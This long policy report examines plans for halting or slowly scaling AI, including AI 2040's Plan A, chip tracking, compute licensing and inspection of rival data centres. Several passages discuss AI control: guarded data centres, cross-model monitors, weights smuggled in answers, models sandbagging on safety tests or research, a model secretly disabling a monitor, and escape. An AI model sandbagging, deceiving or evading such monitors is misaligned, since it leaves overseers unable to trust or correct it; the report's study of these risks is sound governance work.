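But Heron is more capable than the models that the evaluators taught to lie, and it may hide things better. If the detector would catch a deceptive Heron 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 16%. The evaluators cannot tell which of these figures is closer to the truth, because they have no naturally deceptive system of Heron's ability to test the detector on.

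The authority should keep the limit where it is. Heron can stay in use, since it seems unable to escape or to help anyone make a weapon. Researchers can give it work they know how to check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but they shouldn't rely on its opinion on whether its successor would be safe. The ability tests also can't justify building that successor, because the successor might be able to do what Heron can't. If investigators found that Heron had secretly disabled a monitor, the authority would have a good reason to lower the limit.

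### The timetable in *AI 2040*

The most detailed plan for a controlled takeoff is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't expect governments to follow it. It does intend the plan as a prediction of what would happen if they did. The plan is written as a story because the writers think most AI policies prove unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. They compare it with four alternatives, including an unrestrained race and a long shutdown.

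| Period | Capability limit | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 to 2030 | no new models | The United States and China make a deal and set up inspections, and a wider consortium of countries forms |
| early 2030s to about 2035 | rises in agreed steps | Companies in many countries catch up with the leaders |
| about 2035 to 2039 | stays at the level of top human experts | AI systems work on alignment, medicine and most other problems |
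| from 2040 | rises to superintelligence | Governments trust aligned systems with some final decisions, and an intelligence explosion follows |

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, describes how the deal begins. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world stops training new models, probably with equipment to check that chips run only existing ones. This short pause gives governments time to build the system for the later stages. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules.

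In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario but speaks only for himself, describes how the limit would rise. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba keep training and selling AI, but in data centres that both governments can monitor. The two governments raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting systems. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, though they have little say in the decisions. The consortium tries to improve AI mostly through larger training runs, because compute is easier to control than ideas.

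In the mid-2030s the limit stops rising at "top-expert-dominating AI". Scher and colleagues would arguably call these systems superintelligent, since they outperform the best human experts. The AI Futures Project uses the word for systems well beyond these, so a treaty would have to define it.

The plateau limits individual minds much more than groups of them. Kokotajlo gives the example of a billion AI researchers, each about as capable as a human researcher but thinking a hundred times as fast. In one year they would do 100 billion years of human thinking. They would be the fast human-level minds Vinge described, in enormous numbers, so the plan needs separate rules to limit their combined effect.

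### Four principles

In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo sums up the plan in four principles. The governments should buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions, so that AI research continues at a more ordinary pace. Companies should make their research completely public, including how they train models and what they do on their research computers, but keep conversations with customers private. Publication would help safety researchers build on each other's work and let outsiders see which values a company is putting into its AI.

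Kokotajlo also thinks AI should spread widely. He thinks it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last, because a company that automates its own research first can develop AI far beyond what anyone else has or understands. He expects the ban on intelligence explosions and the publication of research to mostly prevent this on their own. If the leaders can't race ahead and have to publish their methods, dozens of other companies can catch up.

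The remaining principle is that governments should be able to reverse the progress, at least partly. During a slow takeoff, factories keep making chips. If the deal collapsed after several years, Kokotajlo says, companies might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without it, and would race much faster. Tom Davidson calls this stock of chips dry tinder in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. How much it matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been anyway. If the chance of extinction was already 99%, a faster race would add little risk. But if it was 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could make extinction much more likely.

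To address this problem, the plan has governments destroy the new data centres if the deal breaks down. The day after publication, Larsen (2026) raised the possibility, in a list of suggestions for further work titled *Plan A*, of a version that limits AI mainly by limiting compute. There would be fewer data centres to destroy, and he thinks this version might be easier to enforce. It would also give up some of the growth that the original plan offers people in return for slowing down.

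### What would permit each rise

Up to the plateau, Plan A relies mainly on control, which means keeping AI systems where they could do little harm even if they wanted to. The systems run in guarded data centres with slow connections to the outside. A model with ten terabytes of weights would need about 32 years to send itself out over a connection with ten kilobytes a second of spare capacity. Guards search people for storage devices as they come and go. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each system and report anything suspicious to people. A data centre with many customers would need a much faster connection, so the monitors there would also have to catch stolen weights hidden in ordinary answers.

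Researchers can test many of these defences. Experts try to break them, helped by AI systems playing the part of a disloyal AI. Researchers also create some truly misaligned systems under strict guard to see how well they can hack computers or manipulate people. These tests can show that Heron can't get past the defences even if nobody knows whether it is honest, although a clever system might deliberately do badly on them. If a system escapes or comes close, the plan is to offer it a trade instead of treating it purely as an enemy.

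Alexander says that none of this would contain a true superintelligence, so going above the plateau requires alignment. Researchers would first use whatever useful work they could get from systems they didn't fully trust to make systems they could trust more. They would then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they would replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI whose good behaviour they could prove.

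Under the plan, once people are very sure that the existing AI systems are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they give the systems the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy. Building a superintelligence requires an alignment method that would provably work at that higher level of intelligence too. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the pause can go on indefinitely if researchers don't find one.

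Officials would still need to agree on what counts as success. Kokotajlo expects the deal to resemble the American and Soviet war effort against Germany more than a single treaty, with hundreds of officials on both sides in constant contact. This contact would help them respond to surprises, but it would also make it easier to trade a safety requirement for something else, which a published threshold might prevent.

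### The economic projections

The AI Futures Project projects that if the plan is adopted, the world economy will grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. At the usual 3% a year, it would grow by about a third. In this projection, annual growth reaches about 85% by 2032 or 2033, and governments then cap it at one doubling a year by giving out tradable permits for compute. The group also projects that only 8% of Americans will have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037.

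A "citizen's dividend" replaces their wages. Alexander reports that it starts at $25,000 per person a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for rapidly falling prices. Paying $1.6 million to everyone in the United States would take about $540 trillion, more than fifteen times the American economy today. The dividend rises 64-fold in two years, while the cap on growth allows the economy to grow only fourfold. Both figures can be right only if the dividend takes a rapidly growing share of the economy or the price adjustment accounts for much of the rise.

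The countries cap growth partly for military reasons. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America would gain a ninefold economic advantage in ten years and could easily crush China. So the countries also agree to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that they can all monitor. This is the separate limit on groups that the plateau requires, and it resembles the cap on growth in Wagner's Delhi Accords, though Wagner's was presumably much tighter.

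The economics commentator Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, thinks the economic argument is weak even if one accepts the technological one, and that this casts doubt on the policies too. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* is more positive about the growth, since existing AI could support years of it with enough data centres, but compares the politics to a fairy tale. Kokotajlo himself expects people to slow social change, because they would still think at their usual speed while their AI assistants thought a hundred times faster.

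The case for taking safe steps doesn't depend on a 200-fold increase. If growth turned out to be 10% a year, researchers would still want to test each level of AI before allowing the next. But the projections help supporters win people over to the plan, because they can promise enormous wealth in return for waiting. If they could promise less growth, governments might find it harder to resist raising the limit early.

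### One project, several projects or a single pause

Miotti's consortium, MAGIC, would put all the most advanced work in one institution. That would leave only one place to guard and one group to persuade that a step was too dangerous. But its researchers would judge their own work, and outsiders would have nothing to compare it with. Plan A instead keeps many companies near the frontier. Each country regulates its own companies, without a global regulator, and everyone can check what the others are doing.

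Several regulators can be more or less safe than one, depending on how they combine their decisions. Suppose each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of ten national regulators can approve the system, the chance of a wrong approval is about 40%. If two governments must both agree, it is only 0.25%. Plan A mixes these arrangements, because the United States and China must both agree to raise the limit, but national regulators apply the rules to their own companies. A lenient regulator might approve a new training method as a small improvement for users and later discover that it had made the model considerably more intelligent.

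The real chance of both governments being wrong would be higher than 0.25%, because they would be reading the same published research and might miss the same mistakes. But public research lets many other scientists look for those mistakes, which MAGIC's closed facilities would make difficult.

A simpler design would let AI develop normally until it began to do most AI research, then pause it once. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and their colleagues propose a milder version in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Thresholds set in advance would define when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. If companies crossed one, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Fist, Khan and their colleagues are not sure that even this would do more good than harm,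 so for now they recommend preparations that would be useful either way, such as better technology for checking agreements.

Waiting avoids slowing development before there is clear evidence of danger. Kokotajlo objects to a single short pause on the grounds that alignment problems will probably keep appearing on the way to superintelligence. Developers may have to stop several times, and sometimes start again with a different kind of network. Some safety measures also take time whenever a company uses them. A three-month pause at the start would not address a problem that first appears two years later, unless the authority could stop development again.

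### Can anyone recognise a safe step?

The hardest objection to controlled takeoff is that the authority might allow a fatal step because all the evidence looked good. Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. A very capable system that knows it is misaligned might hide this until it no longer needs to, so developers can't rely on releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Christiano adds that no available remedy for cheating is reliable yet.

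Even some people who favour slower progress don't know where to put the limit. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz says the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants aligned AI systems to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. That would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Plan A's answer is to stop while control still works and use the time to get better evidence. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment. He thinks a billion fast AI researchers might do it in a few years, provided they are aligned and not deceiving anyone. That condition comes close to assuming that alignment is already solved, and Alexander acknowledges this by calling it a bootstrapping problem. People can start by giving the AIs tasks whose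 results can be checked, but much of alignment research consists of judgements about systems that don't exist yet, and those judgements are much harder to check than a proof.

There is already some reason to worry about the quality of this help. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* in November that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If the systems on the plateau also underperformed, a billion of them might produce much less than would be expected from so many, and human reviewers might not notice what was missing.

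Even if governments adopted the plan, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He still thinks every alternative is worse. Overall, he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

The scenario's small steps also end at the point where they would be most useful. Soon after 2040, its aligned AI systems begin an intelligence explosion, although nobody has experience of anything above the plateau. Alexander says this is only to keep the story moving, and that if the systems asked to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them. But people would then be relying on the systems' own judgement of how long to wait.

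## Counting, concentrating and licensing computing power

To enforce either a halt or a controlled takeoff, governments have to know where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, unlike ideas and finished models, which are easy to copy. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, recommends checking compute because advanced AI requires it, it can be measured, and most of it is in a few places.

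A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 5,800 H100s a hundred days. Those chips would cost around $180 million at 2025 prices and draw about four megawatts, not counting cooling. They are easy to tell apart from phone chips because they have unusually large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices.

### From the factory to a declared site

Very few companies can make such chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the production of fast memory. China has its own growing supply chain, so inspectors would need access to its factories too.

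Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, monitoring covers each chip from the making of its processor and memory through packaging, testing, sale and installation. A factory that inspectors can't monitor has to stop making AI chips until they can. Members may normally sell chips to each other, but selling the machines that make chips requires the whole council's consent. The stricter rule makes sense because a chip is out of date within a few years, while a country that bought a factory's worth of machines and then left the agreement could keep making chips for much longer.

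Chips already sold could train a dangerous model even if all new ones were monitored, so each country has 120 days to find every group of more than sixteen H100s, or other chips of equal power, and bring it into a declared data centre. The country must give the technical body a list of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers, and update the list at least every 90 days.

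The largest data centres are hard to hide. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite images as an independent check because building permits and company announcements are unreliable on their own. For smaller sites, governments would have to go through sales records, interview the technicians who install the chips, and require owners to report the chips they have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips is more promising than looking for buildings, since developers are learning to make many data centres work together as one.

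The 120-day deadline looks optimistic, because Scher and colleagues expect that some places may first have to build more data-centre space for chips from smaller sites. After that, an owner must give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, so that an owner can't report working chips as scrap and reinstall them elsewhere.

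Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does this kind of work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the agency's methods might apply to AI. One method is checking a building's design, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using to make sure that a data centre has no hidden rooms of undeclared chips.

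The nuclear comparison is less helpful once the chips are installed. An inspector can measure the amount and enrichment of uranium, but a chip looks the same whether it is answering users' questions or training a prohibited model.

### Why sixteen chips

Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are linked by very fast connections, or work together on a task. So three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit of sixteen chips.

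An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its rated speed, and a training run might get 40% of that. Sixteen would then sustain

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second,

and would need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the training ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips would need about a month. Scher and colleagues' own estimate for sixteen chips is two years, because they assume that the developer uses less precise 8-bit numbers, which doubles the rated speed, and gets 50% of it. The table gives both versions, along with their view of how hard each group would be to find.

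| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% use | Time with 8-bit numbers and 50% use | Finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 9½ months | 4 months | may be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | under 3 hours | easy |

The row for a thousand chips is the most worrying, because a site of that size could break the ban within a month and nobody is sure that governments could find it. Sixteen chips are much less dangerous, at least until methods improve, and few private individuals own that many. The technical body could lower the limit to eight, which would double the times in the first row. But there would then be many more small groups to look for.

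### Applying for a licence

Suppose a publisher wants to train a translation model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is below the level Scher and colleagues would ban but above the 10²² FLOP at which supervision would start, so the publisher would need permission. Two hundred H100s in a declared data centre could train it in about seventeen days.

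The publisher's application includes all its training code, access to all its data and an estimate of the FLOP the training run will use. Inspectors check that the code uses only approved methods, and examine the data under supervision without taking copies. They can also agree in advance to small changes the publisher might need to make during the run, such as lowering the learning rate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then approve the run in writing. A controlled takeoff could use much the same application, with a higher compute limit and a safety case for the more capable systems.

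At this point the licence is only a document, and inspectors must check that the publisher keeps to it. In a more ambitious design, often called offline licensing, the chips would enforce the licence themselves. Each chip would contain a counter and would work only while it had credit. The publisher's whole run needs 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, and a chip performs about 2.4 × 10²⁰ in a week. The authority could issue a week's credit at a time, as a coded message that only it could sign. If inspectors found something alarming in the second week, the authority would withhold the third week's credit and the chips would stop.

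Shorter credits would let the authority stop a run sooner, but a lost message or a dispute between governments would also interrupt lawful work sooner. A hospital that depended on AI would presumably want more than a week's credit in reserve.

The chips would need a counter their owner couldn't reset and a lock secure enough that even a hostile government couldn't break it. Scher and colleagues' estimate of two to five years for secure remote monitoring also covers these controls, though weaker versions might take only months. Manufacturing new chips with the controls built in would take additional time. Adding them to existing chips could take one or two years, if someone has kept track of where those chips are.

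### Proving that the declared run took place

A counter shows how many operations a chip performed but not what they were for. The publisher could get permission to train a translation model and use the credit to train one that writes computer viruses instead.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a check in which developers save copies of the weights at intervals during training. Suppose the publisher saves a thousand copies over the run. It gives the inspectors a hash of each copy and of the data used since the previous one. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. The publisher can therefore keep its files private without being able to change them later.

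The inspectors then choose fifty of the thousand segments at random. For each one, the publisher produces the saved weights and data, and a computer repeats the training to check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Checking all fifty takes 5% of the compute of the original run. If the publisher had lied about a hundred segments, it would have about a 1 in 200 chance of going undetected. If it had lied about only ten, the inspectors would catch it about 40% of the time, so they would need to check more segments to detect a small amount of cheating reliably.

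A truthfully reported run can also fail this test because computers round numbers. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers, and the differences may grow over thousands of steps. Inspectors would have to allow for some difference or require software that always adds numbers in the same order.

Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run took place. The chips could also have done other work, so inspectors need to account for all of the chips' time. If the power meters show 25 days of heavy use and the publisher can explain only 17, it must still explain the other 8.

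### Telling running from training

During a halt, most declared chips would run existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the speed of the connections between these chips, because they must exchange much more data in large training runs than when answering questions.

For example, an update to a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 100 gigabytes at one byte per weight. A cabinet of chips that could send only 10 megabytes a second would take nearly three hours to send one update, but ordinary training needs an exchange every few seconds. By contrast, a cabinet producing text at 100,000 tokens a second would need to send less than one megabyte a second.

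The connection limit is less effective against training methods that communicate less often. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets groups of chips train separately and communicate about 500 times less often. If each step takes five seconds, a cabinet could train for 42 minutes and then spend nearly three hours sending its update, so training would take five times as long as it would without the limit. Compressing the updates tenfold would reduce the slowdown to 40%. Nobody knows how well such methods would work with thousands of cabinets and the largest models, but a connection limit alone is not a safe way to prevent training.

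Inspectors could also have the chips' memory wiped regularly and then reload only approved models, so that no training progress could build up. The wipes would have to be frequent to be useful, but in a first test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one cabinet took about a day, far too long for a commercial service.

Training a model has also become harder to separate from running one. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which means much of the computing power used in training goes to running the model. A data centre allowed only to run models could produce millions of worked solutions for a much smaller secret site to train on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on the first large stage of training, but says countries may later need rules for further training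 and for running models.

### Inspecting a rival's data centre

American companies won't want Chinese inspectors to read their customers' conversations or copy their weights, and Chinese companies won't want American inspectors to do so either. Cankaya gives the most detailed answer to this problem in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, and asks experts to find mistakes in it.

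In Cankaya's design, Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would first attach a network tap to the cables between its computers. The tap receives a copy of the traffic, calculates a hash of each piece and sends only the hashes to Beijing, while the American company keeps the traffic. Later, Beijing asks about a random selection of hashes, and the company loads the matching records into a guarded group of computers with no outside connection. Those computers repeat the work and report an answer in a form that both sides agreed in advance, such as "approved model, permitted use".

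Because each side would worry that the other had tampered with the equipment, Cankaya avoids relying on any chip that both would have to trust. Separate devices from different supply chains calculate the same hashes and compare them, while guards and cameras protect the wiring. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests that the data centre's owner could monitor everything the inspectors' tap sends out by attaching its own passive tap.

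A spy could still hide a message in the tiny delays between signals, or in the parts of a message that tell the network where to deliver it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an Oxford paper from April 2026, describes a gateway meant to remove such hidden messages. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the system needs, through a kind of coin toss that neither can rig.

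Random checks keep the cost down. If inspectors checked one answer in a million, a company that produced five million forbidden answers would have less than a 1% chance of escaping notice, but one that produced 100,000 would have about a 90% chance. Whether that is good enough depends on what someone could do with 100,000 answers, and Cankaya asks readers to help work out how much cheating would matter.

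Cankaya argues that a government that wants to keep its cheating secret is easier to stop than one that doesn't care, because a single detection exposes it. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. Deterrence works well for ordinary violations but less well for superintelligence, because a government that expected superintelligence to protect it from punishment might not worry much about the penalty. Inspectors would have to catch that government before it succeeded.

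False alarms are also a danger, because a software fault or a cosmic ray might stop a hash from matching. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as a violation would soon cause the agreement to collapse. If they ignored them all, cheats could escape by blaming malfunctions. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for common faults and agree beforehand how much more an owner must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

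Plan A's research transparency would leave companies with fewer secrets to protect from inspectors, though customers' conversations would still be private. Military sites are harder to inspect under any plan. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive data centres use more automatic equipment and admit fewer foreign visitors, though other members might think this unfair. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where there may be no data centre to visit.

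### What is ready, and what it would cost

The older methods in the table need people on site or can't show what a chip is doing. Most of the newer ones, which would let a rival government check a chip's activity without seeing everything, are unfinished.

| Method | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, cameras and seals | in routine use at nuclear sites, and could start at data centres now | needs many inspectors |
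| Satellite images | in use for large data centres | can't show what the chips are doing |
| Repeating parts of a training run | researchers have tried it on small language models | honest results may not match exactly |
| Limits on connections | possible with existing equipment | newer training methods may get around them |
| Wiping memory | an early test | too slow |
| Network taps and a guarded audit room | the parts exist, but the complete system is a design | nobody has tested it against a hostile government |
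| Metered licences enforced by the chip | a design | secure versions are probably years away |

In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that researchers mostly agree that a basic system should include both devices that owners can add to existing data centres and a separate group of computers to check the results. According to the Oxford paper, a demonstration version of its gateway should cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants an American government body and industry to build prototypes together, and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. Harack thinks research done now could make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk.

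Rodriguez and Cox report optimistic estimates from the AI Futures Project that the first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and that checking would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, but they give no breakdown. Cankaya's similar figure, below 10% and ideally below 1%, is a target based on what governments and companies might accept, so it doesn't independently support these estimates.

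At Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s, the estimate of 0.1% to 1% allows roughly $500 to $5,000 for those chips' share of the taps, sensors and audit computers. Setting aside one chip in a hundred for audits would use up the whole 1%. The estimate seems possible if the checks are sparse, but it would be too low if inspectors wanted to repeat 5% of every training run. The wages of guards and inspectors would presumably be extra.

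Rodriguez and Cox also report the project's estimate that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The closest support for this figure is the project's forecast of what China could hide, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and the United States carried out its side competently, the project expects that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute (an 80% interval) without giving unambiguous evidence of cheating. That would leave between 98.6% and 99.9% unhidden. But the forecast is a judgement about a future contest between two governments, so it can't confirm how much compute is in large data centres today.

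The same discussion gives the project's median estimate of the hidden compute as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone finds the chips. At 40% use, that many chips could reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 minutes, so finding 99% of the world's compute would not be enough to enforce the halt they propose. It might be enough for Plan A, because the declared companies would have about a hundred times as much compute and would keep improving their systems. Kokotajlo therefore expects a secret project using smuggled chips to fall behind.

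## Illegal research and secret projects

A secret project with few chips could still catch up if somebody found a much better way to train AI. Enforcers therefore have to look for forbidden research as well as covert projects, meaning secret efforts to build AI beyond the agreed limit. The research may take only a handful of people, some mathematics and a few ordinary computers, while a covert project also needs many chips, the electricity to run them and a staff that keeps quiet for years. Satellites and power records can help to find a covert project but can't detect a new idea, so enforcing the rules on research depends mostly on watching and talking to people.

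### What the ban covers

Scher and colleagues restrict research only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. Their draft names four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would make it significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- ways to spread training over many places that would let someone build superintelligence outside monitored data centres, or get around the compute limits
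- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on a particular application, such as finding new drugs, remains legal as long as it doesn't add to general ability.

A division of the agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue if the government monitored it and let the division review it. Banned research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach, supervise or publish it. The division could move topics between classes and would answer questions from researchers unsure how their work is classified.

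Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reported on Google DeepMind's further work on methods like DiLoCo, which train a model across distant sites. He pointed out that such training undermines policies that rely on watching large data centres. DeepMind had an ordinary commercial reason for this work, since it is hard to find enough power for a huge data centre in one place, but the work would probably still be illegal under the draft.

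The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out at home. Scher and colleagues note that its constitutionality is unsettled. The courts came close to ruling on the question in 1979, when the government obtained an order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. Bomb designs are easier to keep secret than AI training methods, because hardly anyone outside a weapons laboratory has a use for them, while thousands of companies would like cheaper AI.

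### Three difficult cases

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's weights are doing. Alignment researchers would need it during a halt, and the draft seems to allow it because understanding a model doesn't improve it. But learning how a network works sometimes helps people see how to build a better one. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. By the end of that year, a group based mainly at Stanford had used a test inspired by induction heads to design H3, a network meant to handle long texts with less computation than a transformer. The draft would presumably have allowed the induction heads research but might have banned the work on H3.

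The division could treat interpretability as controlled research and review results before publication. That would catch some discoveries like H3, but it would also slow the work that a halt is supposed to leave time for.

Theoretical research is even harder to police. A mathematician can prove why some networks learn from fewer examples without training a model or buying a chip. The draft would still cover her proof if it dramatically reduced the compute needed for more capable general-purpose AI, which she might not know until she had finished it. Once a result is out, it may also be too short to suppress. In 2022, DeepMind trained over 400 models to work out how to divide a compute budget between a larger network and more data. The most useful part of the result, that a network should be trained on roughly twenty tokens for every weight, fits in one sentence.

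The draft is oddly lenient about work that makes models more efficient to run. It restricts methods that reduce the resources needed to *develop* powerful systems, so a more efficient way to run a finished model seems to be legal unless it involves designing a more efficient chip. This distinction made more sense when training and running were separate. Suppose 80% of the compute in a training run is used to have the model attempt problems, and the rest to adjust its weights. A method that cuts the compute needed to run the model by three quarters would then cut the total by 60%. The draft doesn't define "dramatic" precisely enough to settle whether that saving qualifies. A ban on the method would be hard to defend because hospitals and schools would benefit from it, but a covert project could use it too.

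All three cases are difficult because the definition depends on what a discovery will lead to. Officials could make the rule clearer by banning whole subjects, as the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* does for some of them, but that would stop more harmless work. Scher and colleagues' definition is narrower, so the people who apply it need better judgement.

### Watching the researchers

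Scher and colleagues think the job is manageable because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute to this research. The notes to *If Anyone Builds It* cite a 2025 estimate by David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant amount of compute to develop a leading model. These figures are compatible, since far more people can make a useful discovery than can run a project costing billions. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with 150 people, but keeping track of 30,000, with new graduates every summer, would take a large bureaucracy.

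Under the book's draft, each country would set up an agency that knows the country's AI researchers, explains the rules to them and punishes violations in proportion to their seriousness. International officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who do closely related work. They could also monitor where former specialists live and work, and place auditors permanently in high-risk organisations, such as companies that did AI research before the ban. The notes suggest that countries might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence.

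In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so. Under a research ban this clue would mostly disappear, because every AI researcher would have stopped publishing on the forbidden topics. Inspectors would have to ask what each researcher was doing instead, which explains the interest in jobs and whereabouts. These inquiries would also place a heavy burden on people who have done nothing wrong.

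Informants might be more useful than interviews, because a person with something to hide can prepare for an interview. Scher and colleagues want whistleblower programmes. For these to work, an engineer in a secret laboratory would need a safe way to contact someone outside her government, and probably somewhere else to live afterwards.

The book's draft also asks each country for a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A student training a small weather model might find a trick that lets it learn from a tenth of the data, and she may have done banned research without meaning to. She will probably report it if she expects thanks and a new project, but if she expects an official to keep checking her address for the next ten years, she may delete the files or show them to a friend. There is a precedent for offering researchers new work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments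 worried that its unpaid bomb and germ-warfare experts would sell their knowledge abroad, so they funded a science centre in Moscow that paid thousands of them to do civilian research.

Compute checks also help a little. Scher and colleagues would let medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar method in somebody's code would be a sign of forbidden research. This would expose people who tried to use a discovery openly, but not those who kept their runs below the monitoring threshold or took the discovery to an undeclared site.

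### How far ideas can go without large computers

People who doubt that a small group could get far on ideas alone sometimes say that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The best evidence for either side is in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues (2025). They started from an estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for those they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement. Most of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run, above all the transformer. Such a method might halve the compute needed for a small run and cut the compute needed for a huge one by 95%.

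A hundredfold improvement over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, well below the usual estimate of threefold. At the slower rate, it would take eleven years before a training run at the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one trained today at the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the threefold rate, it would take a little over four years. The experiments used models far smaller than those trained at either threshold, so the true rate may lie between 1.5-fold and threefold.

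An innovation that helps only at large scale may not take a large computer to discover. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 with a model trained for three and a half days on eight chips. Training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s could now do in roughly an hour. The compute rules in any of the proposed treaties would have allowed this without permission. The transformer therefore supports both sides, since a small team found it with little equipment, but the people who gained most from it already had enormous data centres.

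The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, a critic of Plan A, argues that human-level AI depends on discovering a new kind of learning algorithm, and that researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results are likely to find it. After that, he expects tens of thousands of people around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Scher and colleagues partly share this worry. They think other approaches to AI would probably need far less compute than today's neural networks, and admit that the agreement they propose wouldn't hold up if one of these approaches succeeded.

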